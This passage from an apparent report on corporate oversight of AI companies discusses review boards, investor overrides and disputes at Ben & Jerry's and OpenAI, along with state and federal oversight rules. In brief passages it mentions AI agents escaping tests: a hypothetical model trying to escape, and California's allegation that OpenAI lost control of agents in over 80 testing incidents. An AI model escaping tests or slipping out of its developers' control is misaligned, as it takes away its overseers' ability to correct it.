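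The Stanford review has at least lasted, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and more than $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI. In one case, researchers building a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realized that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pushed for stronger precautions, the researchers found the existing guidance inadequate, and the review then produced a general framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

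Stanford's panel is only a partial guide for AI companies. Its experience suggests that a mixed group of experts can usefully discuss distant and uncertain harms without exact thresholds, and without angering the researchers it reviews. The panel has widened the range of harms that reviewers consider, but it still reviews one project at a time and doesn't decide strategy, such as how much AI research Stanford should do or how fast. A university grant is also much smaller than a frontier training run, and the researchers have less to lose from a delay. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, because reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 40.

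### Designs between narrow and wide authority

A company can give overseers more authority than reviewing finished models without letting them run everything. Suppose management wants to double its spending on training and let new models help build their successors after three days instead of 14. Overseers would handle this plan differently under each of three intermediate designs.

| Design | What happens to the plan |
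| --- | --- |
| Separate bodies for cases and strategy | One group advises management on the plan; another, with different members, later judges the models that result |
| Advice on strategy with a duty to respond | The overseers can object to the plan; the directors must answer by a set date but may go ahead |
| Veto over a short list of strategic acts | The shorter wait needs the overseers' consent if changes to the wait are on the list; the extra spending does not unless the list covers it |

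Splitting advice and monitoring between separate bodies is the most direct way to deal with self-review, and Adams and Ferreira find that it also encourages candor. Companies in some European countries have both a management board and a supervisory board. In their model, if the management board only advises and the supervisory board only monitors, the chief executive is always open with the advisers because they can't use what he tells them to overrule him. The monitors can then be as independent as possible. Shareholders prefer this arrangement to a single board when the chief executive values control highly enough.

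The prediction depends on the advisers not passing on what they learn. That would be hard to defend at an AI company, because if management told the advisers that a model had tried to escape from a test, the people deciding on its release would need to know. A workable rule might let the advisers keep commercial plans and tentative ideas to themselves but require them to report evidence of severe danger. Management would then be more guarded about the dangers, and the company would lose some of the candor the separation was meant to produce. The separation would also require twice as many qualified overseers, and Anthropic has had trouble filling five seats on one trust.

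A cheaper option would be two committees of the same body. Schuett and colleagues suggest a permanent committee for model releases and temporary ones for matters such as a merger. Separate committees would solve the self-review problem only if members of one could not vote in the other.

Advice that the directors must answer fits most easily with their legal role. It can cover any subject, including ones that no rule anticipated, and a manager deciding what to tell the overseers has less to fear from them if they have no veto. Meta's Oversight Board already combines policy advice to the company with binding rulings on posts. Strategy would need more secrecy than content rules, since a public answer about next year's training plans would help competitors. The directors could answer the overseers privately at once and publish a summary some months later.

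A duty to respond to the board's advice has little effect if management can act before asking for it. Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Their resignations drew attention to the plan, but they could not protest that way again. Advisers on strategy, like those on Meta's content rules, need to see major plans while the company can still change them.

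Only one of these designs, a veto over a short list of decisions, can stop a strategic decision. The list might include starting a training run above a certain size, shortening the wait before a new model works on its successor, giving another organization a copy of a frontier model, or cutting safety staff below an agreed level. Each is specific enough for the company and the overseers to know when the veto applies. The overseers would not write the plan, so they would have less of a stake in it when they later judged a model.

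Any list will leave something out, and managers may find ways around what it includes. A company could split one training run into two that each fall just below the limit. Applying the limit to all the computing power the company uses over six months would prevent this, for much the same reason that a yearly limit on risk works better than a separate limit for each release. The list would also need regular additions as the technology changed. Removals should need the overseers' consent, because otherwise management could escape the veto at the first serious disagreement by taking items off the list.

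The veto and the duty to respond work well together. Overseers could advise on the whole strategy and block only the listed acts. Managers would still have a reason to withhold information about those acts, but overseers can say in advance which documents they need for these particular decisions and refuse consent until they get them.

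## When the company and its overseers disagree

Overseers seldom defy a company's management in public, so there is little evidence about what happens when they do. The longest and best-documented dispute took place at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker.

### Ben & Jerry's and the sales in Israel

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the subsidiary's social mission to an independent board. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably thought would damage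 that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and anything the documents did not assign to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff.

For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and by the board's account Unilever gave way. Closing a factory is an operational decision with social effects, so the operational and social domains already overlapped.

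The dispute over Israel involved the same overlap. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under license since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it has controlled since 1967. In May 2021 the board concluded that sales in the West Bank were inconsistent with the brand's integrity. On July 19 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

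The directors could cite their power over licensing, and Unilever could cite its control of operations, which arguably included the choice of markets. Compromise was difficult because, as Fried and Reiter explain, Israeli law bars sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements and continue in the rest of Israel. Fried and Reiter think the board exceeded its mandate, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability, ingredients and philanthropy, and its articles called that mission "nonpartisan". But the licensing clause was broad, and the merger documents allowed the mission's objectives to evolve. The parties settled before any court decided who was right.

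The chief executive and the board could not even agree on the announcement. The chief executive added a sentence promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board told NBC News that this was not its position.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring to him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He therefore no longer needed the license that the board had refused to renew. The board sued Unilever on July 5, after the transfer had gone through.

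### How the owner outlasted the board

The two sides settled that lawsuit in December 2022 but later disagreed over the settlement. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably withhold its consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. That November the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and censoring the company's statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

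Unilever also controlled funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity whose trustees included members of the board. Ben & Jerry's had been giving the foundation about $5 million a year until Unilever stopped the payments in June 2025, saying that the trustees were resisting an audit. A company may reasonably want to know how a charity it funds spends its money, but the audit also gave Unilever a way to put pressure on people who were suing it.

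In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two members the owner had appointed.

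On August 21, 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf. He acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

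Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and announced plans to replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokeswoman replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement called for. The new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*. They may be as outspoken as the old board, though what happened to it could make them more cautious.

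The dispute has also become personal. Magnum has called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Cohen was still campaigning against the owner in December, according to Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (2026).

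### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than Ben & Jerry's board. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, including its money and staff, and they had no duty to make a profit for investors. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the commercial company, had learned of the decision only moments before the announcement.

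Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, but on Sunday the four remaining directors told staff that his removal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research team and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them too. On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, the board's first interim replacement for Altman.

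Altman returned as chief executive on November 22. Of the four directors who had held out on Sunday, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, but the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Employees also had a lot of money at stake. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of a purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the company at zero. The sale that went ahead in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Many employees may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had treated him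 unfairly.

During the crisis, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of a mission that put humanity's interests above investors'. But most of the staff would have moved to Microsoft and continued similar work there, outside the directors' control.

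The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman. Early press accounts had described it largely as a fight over safety. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, however, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The review found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning the main people affected and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

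OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale separated trust from safety. The two are hard to separate when a board oversees safety. Helen Toner, a director, had found that Altman gave the board wrong information about the safety approvals for GPT-4. A director who doubts the chief executive's word on such approvals has a safety problem even if no model is currently dangerous.

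The review's criticism of the process still matters. The directors gave employees little explanation, so they had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board many did not know. A documented inquiry would have given staff and investors findings to consider before they took sides, though it might not have changed many minds.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

A company can get rid of advisers without overruling them. Google announced an external council on AI ethics on March 26, 2019. Its eight members could only advise the company, and were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness.

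More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

Google's council never gave any advice, so the dispute was entirely about who belonged on it. Google had chosen the members and could drop the project when they became controversial. Consulting employees about the appointments might have avoided the dispute. If the council had had a charter, agreed terms and some say over its own membership, Google could at least have replaced one person without ending the project.

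Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more established board of outside ethics advisers. The board began work in 2018, and in 2019 Axon took its advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board considered a limited trial of Taser-equipped drones for police, and most members voted against it.

After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that May, Axon announced a much broader plan to develop such drones for use in schools. The ethics board had not reviewed this plan. Members who heard about it shortly before the announcement say they asked the company to hold back, but Axon went ahead. After a public outcry, Axon paused the project, and nine members, most of the board, resigned.

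The pause shows that advisers can have some influence when they object in public, though the public criticism probably mattered too. Axon remained free to restart the project, and it later set up a new advisory council. A mass resignation alerts the public to a problem, but it also lets management choose the replacements, and at Axon it removed most of the people who had been willing to oppose the drones.

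### How a company drifts from its mission

An oversight body can also fail without an open dispute, if the company slowly gives up the mission the body was meant to protect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They imagine a bidder who offers to buy a listed company and raise its profits by dropping a costly social commitment. Shareholders who care about the commitment may still sell, because each has almost no influence on the result.

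Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling and would give up $50,000 to preserve the commitment. If that one sale has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, selling has an expected moral cost of only 50 cents. Enough shareholders reason this way for the bid to succeed. Directors who foresee such a bid may abandon the commitment themselves to keep their positions.

OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholder pressure. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who have a large share in future profits and whom the company can't easily replace. An ordinary investor can sell shares or complain, but OpenAI's staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them.

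The chapter considers changing what employees gain from growth. A company could give them more shares if it meets safety targets and fewer if it has serious accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust would be a better judge of safety than the company's board, which might set easy targets if it too were giving safety less priority. But such shares typically depend on results over three years, and some harms may take much longer to appear.

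The company could also raise money through unusual kinds of debt and pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. One kind of bond might not require repayment if the company met its social goals. Another would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Both depend on lenders who care enough about the mission to accept a poor return, and there are probably too few to fund frontier AI.

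Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who dismissed Altman, later concluded that such arrangements were not enough. In 2024, Time quoted their warning that self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially under the pressure of huge potential profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also advises people who think AI is a serious threat not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

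A failed confrontation can speed up the drift. OpenAI replaced most of the directors who had dismissed Altman, and the new directors came from senior positions in government and the technology industry. Fried and Reiter doubt that the current directors will do anything similar soon, partly because they were presumably chosen to behave differently and partly because key engineers could still leave.

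### Fried and Reiter's case for an investor override

Fried and Reiter argue that oversight bodies may do too much, although most critics worry that they will do too little. They study companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors but let self-appointed "guardians" sacrifice some profit for a mission. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for the company to reward guardians for achieving it. If investors can't remove the guardians either, nobody with money at stake can correct a bad decision.

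Such guardians could cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors and also setting back their own mission. Harming investors would not by itself mean the guardians had failed, because the company set them up to put the mission first when necessary. The serious charge is that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI got the opposite of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is an override, or "kill switch", that lets a large majority of investors end the arrangement. They expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. They also expect investors to use the power rarely when humanity is plainly in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

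Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that fit their description. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities depend on the companies' profits, and companies such as Patagonia that have no outside investors. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

| Company | Could investors remove the guardians? | Result for investors | Result for the mission |
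| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben & Jerry's | No | Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by states | The Israeli licensee gained permanent rights |
| OpenAI in 2023 | No | The company nearly collapsed | Altman stayed; most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left |
| Anthropic | Yes, with a large enough majority, until its share listing | No public crisis | No public crisis |

The pattern fits the theory, but three companies are too few to establish it. Ben & Jerry's guardians went about 21 years before their first public crisis, and OpenAI's went between four and five years after the company took outside investment. At that rate of two crises in roughly 26 years, or one every 13, a company would have no crisis in a given three-year period about 79% of the time ((12/13)³). Anthropic's trust was about three years old when Fried and Reiter published their paper, so its lack of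 a crisis would be unsurprising even if the override had no effect. The trust had also barely used its power to choose a majority of the directors.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Anthropic's record may have other causes, including the company's youth and the people in charge. Fried told Gioino that others might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026).

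The harm to investors in the Ben & Jerry's case is real but hard to measure. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the 2021 announcement, and Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But the boycott cannot account for the whole loss, because Unilever also published disappointing results that July, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices.

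The harm to the mission depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the board had done nothing, Zinger would probably have renewed his license and kept selling in the territories. The directors' decision took away their chance to stop him later, which is a real loss, but it did not cause the sales. At OpenAI, Murati and Sutskever eventually left and started their own companies. They might have left anyway, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have been safer if the directors had kept quiet about a chief executive they didn't trust.

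WilmerHale's finding also makes OpenAI a weaker example. If the directors fired Altman because they distrusted him, they did what any board may do, and not necessarily for the sake of the mission. Fried and Reiter say the firing was apparently only partly about safety. In their longer paper, they argue that the motive doesn't matter because the same harm followed.

Both boards were less secure than their legal positions suggested. Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board by transferring assets, and Magnum later changed the rules for membership. OpenAI's staff and investors reversed the directors' decision in five days. Fried and Reiter could reply that a formal override is less destructive than these struggles because everyone knows in advance who can use it and how many votes it takes, which is probably the best argument for having one.

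### When investors should have the last word

The hardest cases for an override arise when the danger is uncertain. Suppose guardians want to hold back a model because they see a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe. If they do, investors have a 95% chance of losing billions of dollars for what will look like no reason, while most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on other people. Investors could sincerely consider the guardians unreasonable even if the public would prefer to wait. Fried and Reiter concede that an override substantially weakens guardians' ability to protect society, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off without one.

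During OpenAI's crisis, investors in Anthropic asked Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. One reason, according to Time, was that even directors chosen by the trust have duties to stockholders. Both these legal duties and the override may therefore have restrained Anthropic's overseers, which makes it even harder to tell whether the override worked.

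Since Anthropic's share listing, outside investors have apparently lost this override to the founders and employees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies employee shareholders as a main source of pressure against the mission.

### Fixed terms, protected funding and smaller steps

Fixed terms are another way to deal with bad overseers. They end one person's service on a date set before any dispute arose, whereas an override can end the whole arrangement over a single dispute. If Ben & Jerry's had adopted a nine-year limit in 2000, its board would have changed regularly and no owner could have used the limit to remove a critic. Magnum introduced the same limit during a lawsuit and counted past service, which removed three directors at once.

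Terms can also be too short. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors feel like the company's owners, and it expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will develop that feeling in one-year terms. A single, non-renewable term of several years would give members time to learn the work and no reason to please whoever decides reappointments.

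Protected funding would have made it harder for Unilever to put pressure on Ben & Jerry's board through the foundation. Yoshino and Lemos, members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies' overseers to have both irrevocable funding and secure terms. Independent auditors can still check a fund, as long as the company can't stop the payments during a dispute with them. In July 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation warned that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). The foundation would not have had to depend on that promise if the money had already been in an independent account.

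Overseers also need a way to enforce their powers. Ben & Jerry's directors had authority over the social mission but, according to the court, no right to sue for the company when they believed the owner had violated it. An AI company's agreement could let the oversight body sue in its own name and name an arbitrator to decide quickly whether a disputed matter belongs to the overseers or to management. Until the arbitrator rules, neither side should be able to take a step the other cannot reverse. Such a rule would have delayed Unilever's transfer to Zinger. At an AI company, it could stop management from handing over a copy of a model while the overseers contest the deal.

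Under these protections, investors might have to put up with a poor decision for years, and a member with a secure term and budget has less reason to listen to anyone. A compromise would let a large majority of investors remove individual members after a waiting period and a published explanation, but someone independent of both investors and management would choose the replacements. Investors could then remove a reckless overseer without taking over or abolishing the oversight body.

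In 2023, OpenAI's directors had secure seats and full legal control, but they still lost the dispute over firing Sam Altman because almost all the staff were ready to leave. Smaller steps might have served them better, such as ordering an independent inquiry into what Altman had told them or holding back a particular release until they had the safety documents. Employees would have been much less likely to threaten to resign over a delayed model than over the sudden loss of their chief executive.

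## Who holds the overseers to account

The ruling against Ben & Jerry's independent directors showed that an oversight body needs someone who can make the company respect the body's mandate. Someone must also be able to tell whether the body is doing its work, because overseers with a secure mandate can still miss meetings or approve everything they see.

### Promises, charters, trusts and agreements with states

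The weakest basis for a mandate is a promise in a blog post or a safety framework. The company can usually change it, and overseers who rely on it alone have no contract to enforce. If the promise was false, however, a state attorney general can sue the company for deceiving the public, and stockholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them about something important when they bought their shares.

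A charter provision is harder to remove because amending a Delaware charter normally takes a vote of both the directors and the stockholders. Anyone can also read the charter. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation hold special shares, so either could sue if its company refused to seat a director it had elected, but users and other members of the public could not.

The wording of such a right matters. OpenAI's foundation has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that its right to remove them is not exclusive. If stockholders can also remove directors, they could dismiss a strict one, although the foundation would choose the replacement.

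A trust agreement can bind the overseers as well as the company. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a negligent trustee, but Anthropic's trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. According to a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company could enforce the agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Those parties would have more reason to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lax.

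OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so it answers to the states. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Anyone can complain to the attorney general, but nobody can compel her to act, and she has many other cases. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public official to represent the people it is supposed to benefit.

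### OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware

OpenAI's memorandum with California has no end date, and the state and the foundation can end it only if both agree in writing. Some of its protections could lapse while the memorandum is still in force, because the foundation controls the company's board only as long as it holds its special shares, and the foundation's directors decide whether to give those shares up.

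The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. Delaware law alone would require only a statement to stockholders every two years. Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available to meet it every quarter. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations before these meetings.

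None of this obliges OpenAI to tell the public what its Safety and Security Committee has done. Not For Private Gain wants the annual report to cover this, along with how the committee learned of safety incidents. The first report was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared when the group checked in September.

The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a few major changes, including a change of control of the company, a new mission, a material cut in the foundation's special rights, and moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice counts only if it contains all the material facts. California can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. But the memorandum gives the state time to object, not an express power to refuse, so the state might have to ask a court to stop the change.

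The committee's powers have less protection. The foundation must give advance notice of a change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice. The committee's approval right rests on a contract, and the state need only receive material amendments to it "promptly", which could mean after they take effect. California is guaranteed three weeks' notice of a headquarters move, but could learn of a revised safety contract too late to object. Delaware's conditions also call for advance notice of significant governance changes.

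The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and sets no fines. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a particular promise. California's decision not to oppose the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information, and the state reserved its other legal rights. It might try to reopen the deal if OpenAI had hidden something important, but a court might well hesitate to take a step as drastic as undoing a restructuring that investors have relied on.

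In September, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found that OpenAI had fulfilled five and presumed it was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as possible breaches: the rule that, on safety matters, directors consider only the mission; the duty to give the foundation enough resources; and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

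Critics of the restructuring wrote the scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* one year after the deal, but its eight presumptions reveal a problem whichever side one takes. OpenAI may be attending every meeting with the Attorney General and answering every question, and the public would not know. Even a commitment that OpenAI has clearly kept can leave the underlying problem unsolved. The scorecard calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board.

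### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued the foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignoring warning signs and failing to follow its own policies. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Both apply to businesses generally, so California can win without proving a breach of the memorandum.

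OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state.

The two sides also disagree about information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If that is right, regular meetings with senior managers did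 not give the state what it needed. The committee may have seen far more than the state did, or no more. Knowing which would tell us a lot about how well the committee can oversee the company.

California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Another way of counting, for example by the number of customers misled, could produce a far larger sum. The court order could matter more than the money, since it might impose safeguards that the committee had not required.

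The foundation is a defendant even though its job is to oversee the company. But the complaint refers to both collectively as "OpenAI", and its introduction blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, without distinguishing what managers did from what the foundation's directors failed to do. A ruling on the directors' role would make it much clearer to overseers elsewhere what the law expects of them.

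### How to judge an oversight body's work

An oversight board's published reasons are the best evidence of whether it decides well. Readers can compare the facts of a case with the rule the board applied and check whether similar cases got similar treatment. But the reasons cover only the matters the board took up, so they don't show what it missed.

An activity report would fill some of that gap. It could state how many models the body reviewed, how many it delayed or approved with conditions, how long each review took, and how often management refused a request for information. At OpenAI, it would supply the total number of models reviewed, which was missing from Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays. The numbers could be misleading, because a committee can inflate its count of interventions with trivial requests, and a strict committee may rarely need to intervene if managers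 bring it better plans.

Attendance is a cruder measure. Companies listed in the United States must name directors who attended less than 75% of their board and committee meetings. That rule now covers Anthropic's directors but not its trustees, who don't sit on the board. OpenAI's foundation files a public tax return that lists each director's average weekly hours. Hours don't measure judgment, but if members of a safety committee reported one hour a week, it would be reasonable to ask how they had time to do their reviews.

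An outside auditor could examine confidential records for a sample of launches and internal deployments, including some that management had not referred to the overseers. For each one, the auditor would check whether it should have been referred, whether the overseers received the papers in time to study them, and whether the company carried out the conditions they set. Existing outside reviews mostly cover other things. The annual review of Anthropic's safety policy covers the company's procedures, and the embedded assessors at OpenAI examine its models and monitoring.

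Overseers who choose their own auditor might pick a friendly one, and management could use an audit against them, as Unilever arguably did when it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. A state attorney general would be more neutral in choosing the auditor. California's memorandum already lets the state charge OpenAI's foundation for experts, but only to review the changes that require 21 days' notice.

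Fixed terms and removal for cause let someone act on evidence about an oversight body's work, though they don't produce that evidence. When a term ends, someone has to decide whether the member has done enough to be reappointed. At Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation, however, the existing members choose who serves. A rule on removal should define cause narrowly, for instance as repeated absence or an undisclosed conflict of interest, so that nobody can remove a member for an unwelcome decision.

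Conflicts of interest are hard to judge from outside. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from Musk v. Altman showed that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's first members. A stake in a supplier of computing power gives a director a personal reason to favor rapid growth, whether or not it has changed any decision.

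Kolter's testimony came from the same trial, so two of the most useful pieces of public evidence about OpenAI's overseers exist because a co-founder sued the company.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons and gets public answers from the company. The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less.

| Body | What outsiders can see | What remains private |
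| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A description of its powers; its chair's court testimony | Its decisions and reasons; the number of reviews; the 2024 consent and the contract that define its authority |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors, grants and tax returns | How directors with two seats handle conflicts; what support the company provides for oversight |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees; some of its choices of directors; the powers described in the prospectus and safety policy | Its advice to the company; its reasons for choosing directors |
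| Anthropic's board | The charter and stock-market filings | Most of its discussions of safety decisions |

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, described the foundation's role narrowly when he testified in Musk v. Altman. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the foundation had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to describe all its duties. Still, the foundation's oversight of the company's safety decisions was one of the main reasons two states let the restructuring go ahead. Not For Private Gain noted in September that the foundation had no chief executive.

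### The four sets of outside rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed terms on internal oversight. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI (2026) lists its signature in its policy agenda.

Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must make someone responsible for overseeing severe risks. This can be a committee of the company's own directors, acting in the board's supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, such as a council. The executive who monitors these risks should not also run research or product development. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These terms deal with policy, meaning the company's procedures for finding and reducing risk, and touch on strategy,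 because the resources come out of the company's budget. But a launch doesn't need the overseers' approval.

California's SB 53 lets developers design their own internal oversight. A large developer's published safety plan must describe its governance practices and how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require an independent overseer. Only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation.

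The part of SB 53 most useful to overseers requires a large developer to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Kolter should see these reports too, because he receives whatever OpenAI regularly gives the company's directors. If the channel had worked well, employees worried about the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack could have reached the board without going through their managers.

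New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI* describes the law's duty to report incidents of critical harm and its new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law doesn't give an internal oversight body any decisions to make, but outsiders could use the incident reports to ask what such a body knew about an incident and what it did.

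At the federal level, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from these groups and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

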